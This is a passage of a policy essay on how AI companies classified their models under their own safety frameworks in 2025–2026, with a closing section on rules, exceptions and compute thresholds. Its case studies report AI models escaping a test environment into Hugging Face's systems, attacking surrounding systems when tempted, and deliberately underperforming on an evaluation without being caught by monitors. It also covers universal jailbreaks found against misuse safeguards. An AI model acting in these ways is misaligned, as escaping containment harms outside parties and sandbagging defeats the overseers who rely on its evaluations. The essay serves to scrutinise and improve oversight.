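The decision now depended on the safeguards rather than the model, and the framework gives less guidance about safeguards. Some of the evidence was impressive. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to do so 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. When testers tried to get around Astra's restrictions on cyberattacks, it refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent. But OpenAI had not published a figure that would count as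 sufficient, so outsiders could not check whether 91.5 percent met the standard or whether OpenAI had set the standard partly in light of that result. The framework had also required OpenAI to halt development until it specified safeguards for a Critical model, and in August the company paused some work while continuing smaller-scale training under stricter controls.

A rule-out can also fail because the company rewrites the obligations tied to it. Anthropic expected that some safeguards for its higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. It could have redefined those safeguards to make compliance easy, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose, so it openly changed its commitments before any model reached those levels. Under the new version, reaching the AI research threshold obliges Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its published list, a much lighter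 burden than a pause.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met that threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its expected future models and overall rate of progress, and that a day earlier it had judged that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. In February, when reaching a lower threshold would have required a formal case that the risks were under control, the company had decided that its newest model fell short, despite its doubts. Nine months of progress could explain the difference, but so could a tendency for companies to admit crossing a threshold more readily when less depends on it.

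## Disputed classifications of AI models in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic made its two judgments about AI research ability nine months apart, so they can't show by themselves whether companies more readily admit that a model has crossed a threshold when less depends on it. Other disputes help because in several of them the company published both its rule and its reasons for applying it as it did. A decision that suits the company is weak evidence of rationalization, since an honest judge would sometimes reach it too. The evidence is stronger if a company treats doubt differently depending on how much it stands to lose, or explains what a rule means only once it has a model to release.

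### Models released without a safety report

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, to the public without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google and OpenAI had both promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for significant new public releases. Google said that this release was "experimental" and that it would publish the card once the model was generally available, but critics pointed out that people were already using it.

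Google's promise concerned models the public could use, regardless of how finished the label said they were. An unfinished model can do as much harm as a finished one. Google did publish a short model card in mid-April, earlier than its own reading of the exemption required. This was about three weeks after the launch and two months before it declared the model generally available.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and said it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". A day later it issued the current version of its Preparedness Framework, which covers "every frontier model" that it plans to release. OpenAI gave o1 and o3, two models built for harder reasoning, as examples, but did not define the term and left doubtful cases to its Safety Advisory Group. Since GPT-4.1 was weaker than those models at hard reasoning, its classification was defensible.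 But each new flagship model raises the standard for "frontier", so a company that improves quickly can exempt models that it would have documented fully a year earlier.

Preparing a model card takes some staff time and might briefly delay a release. Unless the tests had gone badly, which no public evidence suggests, neither company had much to gain by withholding one, so haste seems the more likely explanation.

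### Claude Opus 4 and the easier security standard

At the time, Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. On May 22, 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic used these safeguards because it could not rule out, as it had with earlier models, that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for requiring them.

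Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer required protecting a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, from theft by insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process them. Anthropic called these people "sophisticated insiders" and treated the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that outsiders could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered, and that the company had quietly weakened the standard just before having to meet it.

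If Anthropic had wanted only to save money, it could have claimed that Claude Opus 4 was still below the threshold. Instead it took on real costs, though smaller ones than it had committed to in its policy at the start of that month. It may have changed the policy for an honest reason, having learned while building its defenses that stopping its own trusted engineers is much harder than stopping outsiders. Judging whether the change was self-serving would require knowing whether Anthropic's security staff thought the old standard was mistaken or merely expected to miss it.

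### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the coding model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out.

OpenAI had used three tests, and every earlier model had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor on two of them. On the third, which required whole attacks on simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8. OpenAI regarded success on all three as necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the simulated networks lacked the active defenses of a hardened target. The model also solved none of a separate set of multi-stage attacks from Irregular, an outside security company, and a company looking for a reason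 to stay below the threshold could have cited that result.

The dispute was about what the High rating required. OpenAI's framework requires the company to protect a model with this rating from theft, prevent misuse by customers, contribute to better cyberdefense, and guard against misalignment when it uses the model widely inside the company. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not put the misalignment safeguards in place. It held that they were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

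Four passages of the 2025 framework bear on this reading.

| Passage | Wording | Role of long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of High cybersecurity ability | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of every other risk | Part of the danger |
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity ability | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment | Not mentioned |
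| Possible responses to long-range autonomy | Require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area | Heading of the row only |
| Claims that could show a misaligned model is safe | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" | Something for OpenAI to demonstrate |

OpenAI's reading fits the first passage. If the danger arises only when a model has both abilities, the safeguards were never meant for a model with only one, just as the groom's rule against drinking was never meant for the ceremonial sip. The third passage can support either side. On a strict reading, OpenAI also owed such a report for every model it had rated High in biology, starting with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025.

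The critics' reading fits the text better, though, mainly because of the fourth passage. The framework already allowed OpenAI to argue in a safeguards report, with evidence, that a model lacks autonomy, as a way of meeting the requirement. OpenAI instead used that argument to conclude that the requirement did not apply.

The difference matters because the evidence was thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. It wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had the necessary autonomy, but in the same document it reported that the model's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers had also seen the model make progress on difficult security tasks over tens of hours.

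In the same document, OpenAI treated possible cybersecurity ability as real because it could not rule it out, but treated possible autonomy as absent because it had not found it. If OpenAI had consistently treated doubt as crossing the threshold, it would have applied the misalignment safeguards too.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaint that followed. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, the California law that makes such frameworks binding. It argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led public rankings for completing tasks unaided. The group added that if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

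OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said proxy tests had not shown long-range autonomy and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also called its own wording ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

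Some of the evidence suggests that OpenAI acted in good faith. It raised the ambiguity itself, in a note in the system card, before the Midas Project's complaint became news. The phrase "in conjunction with" was also in the rule from the start, so OpenAI did not invent the distinction in February.

However, OpenAI says it noticed the problem only "recently", which means at about the time the safeguards would have become compulsory for cybersecurity. It then released the model under the reading it preferred and left correcting the rule for a later version. OpenAI was monitoring its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report. Under the stricter reading, it would have had to build better monitoring or restrict its own researchers' use of the model. That gave OpenAI a motive, but nobody has shown that the motive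 affected the decision. Drafts or messages from April 2025 could show whether the people who wrote the rule already understood it the way OpenAI now reads it.

OpenAI also had to judge whether its safeguards against misuse were good enough. Its testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. That jailbreak worked within 200 tries on 78 percent of the forbidden requests in a test set. OpenAI decided that these findings did not have to delay the launch, partly because it would monitor users' accounts for signs of an attack. That decision may have been right, but OpenAI had not said how many jailbreaks would make it delay.

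### The models that entered Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. It later added that it had never intended to release the research model, and had shut it down and restricted access to it after the incident.

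Critics quickly asked whether the models had reached the Critical threshold. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quoted several who thought they had. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that "a plain reading" would put the models at that threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

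One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened and critical systems. Johnston also anticipated that OpenAI might say a model could break into a company without showing that it could exploit the most severe kinds of flaw, such as those that give control over the core of an operating system. OpenAI might also say that two companies' systems may not count as "many".

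The other way to reach Critical is to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets. This route has no such conditions, and the critics' case here is strong. OpenAI wrote in its first disclosure that advanced models could now "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems". It could still have argued that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, or that no single model met the definition, since it had attributed the incident to a combination of models. It made neither argument in public.

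When Nolan asked whether the models met the Critical standard, OpenAI did not answer directly and promised a technical report. On July 28 it said it would take the completed review to its Safety Advisory Group "under our Preparedness Framework". On August 7 OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. It did not explain whether the incident had led anyone to reconsider Sol's rating.

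On August 26, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarized the investigation and attributed the incident mainly to the research model. It called the incident a "warning shot" but gave the model no rating. Six days later, OpenAI described Astra as the first model it was designating Critical, so the research model had never received that designation. OpenAI did not disclose in its announcements whether the Safety Advisory Group judged the research model to be below the threshold or never formally rated it.

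OpenAI may not have thought it had to rate the model. Its framework calls for tests before deployment, and this model was never going to be deployed to customers. But the framework also allows for tests during development, and it covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance what AI can do. Whether an experimental model counts as such an agent is another unclear case for the Safety Advisory Group to decide.

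OpenAI's silence was probably not a way to keep working on the research model, because the company had already shut it down. But a Critical rating would have meant admitting that OpenAI had developed a Critical model without the safeguards its framework requires during development, at a time when state attorneys general were asking questions. In a multistate letter of August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. Fear of legal trouble could explain the lack of a formal rating, but so could the ordinary slowness of a complicated investigation.

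The incident also revived the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks like the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of models' reasoning had not covered these evaluations, and estimated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That shows that such safeguards are useful, but the stricter reading might not have prevented the incident. The framework requires the safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could have argued that an evaluation is not a deployment.

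### Astra and the framework OpenAI meant to replace

OpenAI was noticeably more open about Astra than about the research model. It made its doubts public a day after reaching them.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and published some of the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In trials run by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and used them to take control.

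This evidence gives some idea of what OpenAI means by Critical. A browser and an operating system are only two products, but millions of people depend on such software, and the attacks were of the most serious kind. That could be a principled reason for rating Astra above the July models, and it matches the doubt Johnston had raised. But OpenAI did not compare Astra with the July models, so readers can't tell whether severity was the reason for the higher rating.

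OpenAI paused only some of the work on Astra, although its framework required a halt until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have halted all the work from August 7, because it already thought the model might be Critical. On a lenient reading, the duty to halt began only with the formal rating on September 1, and OpenAI never had to halt because it considered its safeguards sufficient by then.

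On August 28 OpenAI restarted a large training run it had been holding back for future versions of Astra. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. If a company can keep working while it is unsure of the rating, then announce the rating once the safeguards are ready, a rule that requires work to halt when a model is rated Critical may never stop anything. However, OpenAI accepted burdens before it had to, including delays and heavy monitoring, and the rule might have led it to do so even without formally applying.

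The rating caused only some of those setbacks. OpenAI had stopped some of its research immediately after the Hugging Face incident, before it suspected that Astra was Critical. It gave both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. The attorneys general had written only three days before the first Astra announcement, so outside pressure may also have contributed. A high rating can help a company's sales, because security teams can infer from it that the model is unusually good at finding flaws. It would therefore be unfair to look for self-interest only in lenient ratings.

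OpenAI released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught.

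This finding is a problem for any decision that a model is below a threshold, because a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model can underperform undetected. It doesn't cast doubt on Astra's cybersecurity rating, because Critical is already the highest level. OpenAI's framework addresses underperformance by using a cautious estimate of what the model would have scored if it had tried. But somebody has to choose that estimate, and a company that wants a low rating has a reason to choose a low one. OpenAI stressed that it had seen the evasion mainly when it asked for it, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

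OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical, but it made its first Critical decision before doing so. On August 18 it said that the framework would "evolve", and Axios reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI still repeated the 2025 definition of Critical in its September 1 announcement, and it gave no date for a new version there or in the release two days later.

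In February, OpenAI had also promised to make its reading of "in conjunction with" explicit in a later version. That would openly revise the rule, and the added clarity would be an improvement. But it would not show that the old rule already had that meaning when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Anthropic's findings that its models fell short

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The model had already mastered most of the company's automated tests, so they could no longer help rule out that ability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could make the model a replacement for such a researcher within three months.

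Those employees used the model every day and knew the job, so they were probably as qualified as anyone to answer. But there were only 16 of them, and they worked for the company that wanted to release the model. OpenAI had similarly fallen back on internal experts to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous.

The two companies responded differently to the remaining doubt. Under its rating of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic did not have to make a formal case that the risks were under control, but it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. It said it would rather meet the higher standard than make difficult calls about a blurry threshold. This greatly weakens the suspicion that it kept the rating low to avoid the work. OpenAI could also have written a misalignment report for GPT-5.3-Codex that month, while maintaining that none was required.

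Anthropic's biology judgment of November 2026 has attracted less dispute. The company concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold, for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, although it already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower one, for known weapons. It had revised the higher threshold only six months earlier, in May. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Agreement from an outside critic is some evidence that an impartial judge could have reached the same verdict, but weaker evidence that the tests would have caught a model that did cross the threshold.

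### Which way the decisions went

The table lists each decision with the estimated cost of the safeguard at stake. The estimates are rough because the companies have published few figures.

| Case | Decision | Direction | Cost of the safeguard at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | "Experimental", so no model card yet | Lenient | Low: a report and perhaps a short delay |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Not a frontier model, so no system card | Lenient | Low: a report |
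| ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Fewer insiders covered | Lenient | Probably high: defenses against trusted staff |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3, because Anthropic could not rule it out | Cautious | Moderate: filters and security |
| GPT-5.3-Codex rating, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity, because OpenAI could not rule it out | Cautious | Moderate: monitoring and limits on customers |
| GPT-5.3-Codex misalignment safeguards, February 2026 | Not required | Lenient | High: new controls on OpenAI's own research |
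| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Below the AI research threshold | Lenient | Moderate, and Anthropic did much of the work anyway |
| Research model in the Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | No published rating | Lenient by default | Low for a model already shut down, but a legal and public embarrassment |
| Astra, August and September 2026 | Critical, then released | Cautious | High: delays and costly monitoring, partly begun already |
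| Anthropic's AI research ability, November 2026 | Threshold met | Cautious | Low: goals that are not binding |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Below the threshold for novel weapons | Lenient | Uncertain |

If companies made these decisions to save money, they would be cautious mostly when caution was cheap. The cases fit that pattern only loosely. Google and OpenAI were lenient about documents that would have cost them little, and OpenAI was cautious about Astra even though that was expensive.

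The cases fit a different pattern somewhat better, in which companies tended to accept a higher rating when their safeguards were ready or nearly ready. OpenAI had spent months building protections against misuse before it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High. It didn't yet have adequate misalignment safeguards, but it decided that those were not required. Anthropic eased its security standard and declared that ASL-3 applied, both within about a week.

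This pattern fits a responsible company that sees a threshold coming and prepares for it, but it also fits a company that puts off admitting a crossing until the admission would cause little disruption. Only a case in which a company announces a crossing before it is ready, and has to wait, would distinguish the two. Astra comes closest, since OpenAI made its doubts public while many of the new controls were still unfinished, and delayed parts of the model's development and release.

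Eleven decisions are too few to establish a tendency, and they are not a fair sample, because reporters and watchdogs pay attention when a company seems to have excused itself from its own rules, while hardly anyone writes about a model that was plainly below a threshold. A "lenient" verdict in the table may also be correct. Measuring bias would require all of a company's close calls, including unpublished ones, each judged by people who did not know which model they were rating or what consequences their rating would have.

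## Allowing genuine exceptions without inviting false ones

Blind ratings of every close call might show how biased an AI company is, but the company has to write its rules long before anyone has those ratings. Allowing no exceptions would be the simplest protection against convenient ones, but it would also block genuine ones. A groom who had resolved not to drink would have to refuse the ceremonial wine, and a woman in labor would have to go without an epidural because she had once resolved to.

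### The case for flexibility

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart's 1956 paper *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* considers a rule that gives the best result in 99 cases out of 100. Smart argued that if someone knows she is facing the hundredth case, keeping the rule is superstitious "rule-worship". She values the rule for its results, so she has no reason to keep it when she knows that doing so will make them worse. But Smart assumed she was completely confident that her calculations were impartial, and a tempted person isn't justified in being that confident.

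Suppose she always recognizes the one genuine exception in a hundred cases, but her wishes also make her see an exception in 5 percent of the other 99. She will make about six exceptions, five of them false. If a false exception does as much harm as a genuine one does good, she would do better to keep the rule every time, even in the one case where it is wrong. Exceptions are worth allowing only if she can get her error rate down to about 1 percent, or if the genuine one matters about five times as much as each false one, as the epidural might but the champagne hardly could.

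The legal scholar Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why even a well-chosen rule will sometimes be wrong. A restaurant owner who wants to spare diners from disturbance puts up a sign forbidding dogs. The sign keeps out a dog that would sleep under the table but does nothing about a screeching parrot. Yet if the waiter may ignore the sign whenever following it wouldn't serve its purpose, he is applying the purpose, and the sign adds nothing. A rule can restrain him only if he sometimes follows it to a poor result. Schauer thought such results could be worth accepting when there is reason to distrust the person who would otherwise decide.

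*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow, compares the costs of working out a law's details before and after people act. Lawmakers can list the chemicals that nobody may pour down a drain, or they can forbid "unreasonable" disposal and leave a court to decide later what that means. A detailed rule costs more to write but less to apply. If the rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, while the loose standard costs 10 to write and 6 per case, the rule becomes cheaper after 18 cases. Detailed rules are therefore worth writing for common situations, but often not for rare, varied ones.

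Frontier AI models seem to be the rare, varied kind, since each company releases only a few a year and they differ a good deal. Judged on cost alone, a loose standard is therefore better for them. But this reasoning depends on the standard being applied fairly, and a company applying a loose standard to its own product may not do that.

### The harm that strict rules do

Ainslie (1999) argued in *The Dangers of Willpower* that strictness can also harm the person who practices it. Someone who treats every choice as a precedent may become legalistic, caring more about how a meal will look on her record than about the meal. She also has a motive not to notice her lapses, because admitting one would lower her confidence. If she does notice, she may limit the damage by giving up on a whole class of occasions. A smoker who repeatedly fails after dinner can decide that he can't resist after meals,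 and stop trying. Ainslie calls such an area a "lapse district", an exception that can last for years though nobody argued for it.

Ainslie also thinks people choose rules that are easy to enforce over rules that would serve them better. "Eat what you need" might give a dieter the best life if she could keep to it, but she can't count needs the way she can count calories. The rules that are easiest to count then come to dominate, which Ainslie sees in misers and people with anorexia. In the Bénabou–Tirole model, compulsive rules come instead from the fear of discovering that one's will is weak.

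Ainslie supports the point about counting with experiments by the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and colleagues, in which people chose repeatedly between a larger payment and a smaller one. When taking the larger payment shrank later payments, most people soon learned to take the smaller one. When taking the larger payment instead lengthened the wait before the next choice, so that they earned less in the time allowed, they tended to keep taking it. They generally switched once Herrnstein pointed out the delays. Ainslie admits that this is evidence about what people notice rather than about self-control.

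He doesn't recommend loose rules either. A dieter without a clear line can keep making plausible exceptions until the diet is useless, without ever clearly breaking it.

### Why reopening every case defeats the rule

McClennen (1993) defends a firmer attitude in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between maxims and the rules of a practice. A maxim such as "take the coast road on Fridays" sums up experience, and a driver can drop it as soon as she hears that the road is blocked. People who take part in a practice give up the right to decide each case by going back to the reasons behind its rules, so a batter in baseball can't get a fourth strike by showing that it would make a better game.

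McClennen uses the story of Ulysses to show what people gain by giving up that right. Ulysses would most like to sail past the Sirens freely, but he would rather accept the burden of precautions than end up on their island. Because he expects to reconsider his plan when he hears them sing, he has his crew tie him to the mast. A sailor who could keep to his plan would get past without ropes. Because people in societies have the same trouble keeping to their plans, societies use inspectors and penalties, which require money, reduce privacy and freedom, and still secure only partial obedience.

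Thoma's objection, that a tempted person would prefer a way of deciding that excuses only today, applies to this argument too. Following a practice also still requires judgment. The batter can't ask for a fourth strike, but an umpire still has to decide whether the last pitch was a strike.

McClennen does allow some exceptions. He criticizes the sailor for changing his plan without learning anything new, so the criticism would not apply if the sailor had learned that the ship was sinking. McClennen also allows people in a practice to debate its rules and change them by an agreed procedure, provided they don't use the procedure to benefit themselves at the expense of the others. Smart would allow an exception to someone whose judgment is impartial. The practical problem for both is how a person with something to gain can show that she qualifies.

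### Deciding before the temptation

One remedy is to list the exemptions in advance. A man who writes "no alcohol, except the wine at a wedding ceremony" in January can take the sip in June without arguing with himself, and because toasts aren't on the list, he has a reason to refuse the champagne. Lists fail when something unforeseen happens, and each item on a long list creates another boundary to argue over. People can also include exemptions they already want. The best evidence for this remedy is indirect and covers only a single session. In Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiment, committing to criteria in advance removed the discrimination.

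Another safeguard is a safety margin. The woman who wants to keep her monthly restaurant spending within 100 could set her limit at 90. If she also judges each month partly by the last, she needs a wider margin. In the model of drifting limits, she should start at 80 if she gives last month half the weight, and at zero if she gives it a weight of 0.9. A margin therefore protects mainly people who still consult their original limit.

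The margin means she misses some harmless dinners. It can also stop working, as it does for people who set their watches ten minutes fast and soon learn to subtract the ten minutes. Margins are supported by arithmetic like this and by ordinary engineering practice, but experiments on personal rules have not yet tested them.

### A limited stock of exceptions

A person can also allow herself a fixed number of exceptions without having to justify them. Sharif and Shu (2021), in *Nudging persistence after failure through emergency reserves*, tested this on 273 students and staff at an American university. After a week of normal walking, each participant received a daily step goal 20 percent above their usual average. For the next four weeks, one group had to reach the goal five days a week and another had to reach it all seven. Two more groups had a seven-day goal with emergency skips. One could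 skip two days a week, and the other could skip eight days at any time during the four weeks.

| Weekly goal | Days per week on which people reached their step goal | Success on the day after a failure | Success after the first failure of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 2.83 | 37% | 38% |
| Five days | 3.11 | 44% | 42% |
| Seven days, with two skips a week | 4.00 | 55% | 60% |
| Seven days, with eight skips over four weeks | 3.82 | 48% | 54% |

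The last column covers failures in the first five days of the week, before anyone could have met a five-day goal. A seven-day goal with two skips requires as many days of walking as a five-day goal, yet people with the skips walked more and recovered better. Only one of the differences from the five-day group, 48 versus 44 percent, could easily be due to chance.

Sharif and Shu think the reserve turns a failure into a kind of progress. Participants kept their records on a shared spreadsheet, which showed a blue bar for a successful day and also for a day when they applied a skip. When people with skips failed and did not apply one, they did no better the next day than the other groups. That fits the explanation, but participants chose whether to apply their skips, and those who did may have been more motivated.

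In a second study, 1,206 people played online word-search games, and the experimenters made the second game too hard for about half of them. After failing it, people with a reserve of one emergency point tried 2.02 of the three remaining games on average, compared with 1.79 for those with an equivalent easy goal and 1.50 for those with a hard goal and no reserve. After succeeding, people with the reserve tried 2.04 and people with the hard goal and no reserve tried 2.03. So failure discouraged people with a hard goal and no reserve but hardly affected people with the reserve. However, the reserve and easy-goal groups did not differ reliably in how much failure discouraged them.

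An earlier experiment, described in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that people dislike spending their skips right away. People who could fall back on a reserve persisted longer at a game than people who had to win it to reach their goal.

This is the best experimental evidence for any of the remedies, though it concerns giving up after a lapse more directly than false exceptions. Still, a skip has a useful property for both problems. Someone who uses one doesn't need to argue that today is special, and she can see on the spreadsheet that she has one fewer left, whereas Ainslie's smoker has to predict what precedent a cigarette will set.

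People can use a reserve for bad reasons as well as good ones. Someone who uses both skips out of laziness by Tuesday has none left if they catch the flu on Wednesday. Nobody knows how large a reserve should be. Sharif told Knowledge at Wharton that finding the best size was the next step for research. A reserve also makes sense only where a single exception does little harm. An AI company could reasonably allow itself two late test reports a year, but not two releases of a dangerous model without safeguards.

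### Making an exception slower and more expensive

The wedding guest could write down his reason for the exception and agree to accept it in every similar case. This blocks an exemption he wants to use only once, unless he words the reason so narrowly that it covers only his sister's wedding. Having a friend describe the class of similar cases would help, as would listing five occasions the reason would cover before he decides on this one. Sussman and Alter's participants chose presents about 15 percent cheaper after listing past occasions for giving them.

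Tetlock's mock jurors also judged more carefully when they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdicts, though they had no preferred verdict to defend. But a person who writes down a convincing reason for an unjustified exception gives herself a lasting precedent. Writing down reasons may also make her more legalistic, as Ainslie complains rules in general do.

Requiring people to decide on an exception in advance can keep temptation from swaying the decision. Suppose a woman may exempt herself from a rule only if she decides some time before the tempting reward is available. The hyperbolic formula gives the notice she needs. If a larger reward of 100 is available a day after the smaller one, and k is 1 per day, she starts to prefer the smaller reward half a day before it is available if it is worth 60, three days before if it is worth 80, and eight days before if it is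 worth 90. If she has to decide earlier than that, she will still prefer to wait for the larger one. The required notice is longer when the two rewards are closer in value.

The evidence for preference reversals supports this, although Enke and colleagues found them smaller than the old curves implied. A study of people asking for exemptions after different delays would provide more direct evidence. A delay doesn't help when the wish lasts, as when a company wants to release its model as much in three weeks as it does today, or perhaps more if a rival has launched one in the meantime. A delay also makes some genuine exceptions useless, since a woman in labor cannot give a day's notice. In an institution, the main benefit of a delay is that it gives other people time to examine the request.

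### Who has to be convinced

Reversing the burden of proof means that whoever wants the exception has to show that it is genuine, and a doubtful case stays under the rule. How much proof to demand depends on the two possible mistakes. Let L be the harm from exempting a case that the rule should have covered, and C the harm from refusing a genuine exception. If p is the chance that the rule should cover the case, exempting it does less expected harm only when

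p < C / (C + L)

If wrongly exempting herself and wrongly following the rule are equally bad, a person may exempt herself whenever the exception is more likely than not to be genuine. If wrongly exempting herself is 99 times worse, she has to be 99 percent sure. This argument for the reversed burden is weak for a decision about eating rum cake, but strong for a shuttle launch or a model that might help someone build a weapon.

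The reversed burden of proof stops people from treating "nobody can show that this is forbidden" as permission. It also blocks some harmless exceptions, and a company whose models nearly all turn out to be safe will resent paying for precautions. A person who wants an exception can still persuade herself that she has met the burden. The evidence consists of individual cases. NASA's engineers had to prove that there was danger and could not, while Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards when they could not rule danger out.

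That is why it helps to use a judge with no stake in the result. She doesn't want the champagne, and she can catch abuses of the other remedies, such as a reason worded too narrowly or a suspiciously low estimate of p. But using her costs money and takes time, and she usually knows less than the people she judges. She may also refuse too often if wrong refusals never hurt her. If the people she judges choose and pay her, she may be independent in name only.

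An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on that last problem. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied auditors whom factories hired to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors gave much more accurate readings and that the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things together, it cannot show which mattered most. It also concerned smoke and dirty water, which an inspector can measure again, whereas repeated tests of an AI model's abilities may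 share the same flaw.

### Counting computation instead of testing for danger

Lawmakers have tried to avoid disputed judgments about AI models by counting the arithmetic operations used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its most heavily regulated class if training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also uses 10^26 to define the models it covers.

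Compute thresholds are far more precise than a phrase like "many hardened systems". A developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training begins, and test results can't change that figure afterward. In Ainslie's terms, the criterion is countable. It is not quite a bright line, because there is little reason besides roundness to choose 10^25 over 2 × 10^25, but a developer can't change a number set by statute.

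The number is a poor stand-in for danger, and it errs in both of the directions Schauer describes. A large model could be harmless, and a small one trained on biological data could be dangerous. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion parameters to process each token, or piece of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests.

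The fit between computation and danger also gets worse with time. Suppose developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability. A model that needed 10^26 operations would need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and 3.7 × 10^24 a year after that. An equally dangerous model would then fall below the American threshold first and the European one later. Developers can also dispute what to count, such as the computation an older model used to generate training data for a new one.

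The EU's AI law combines several remedies for models that its threshold misclassifies. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue to the European Commission that the model should be left out of the stricter class as an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in that class. The threshold therefore determines who has to justify an exception, and someone outside the company decides on exceptions. The Commission has its own interests, including the growth of European AI, but it doesn't earn anything from a particular launch.

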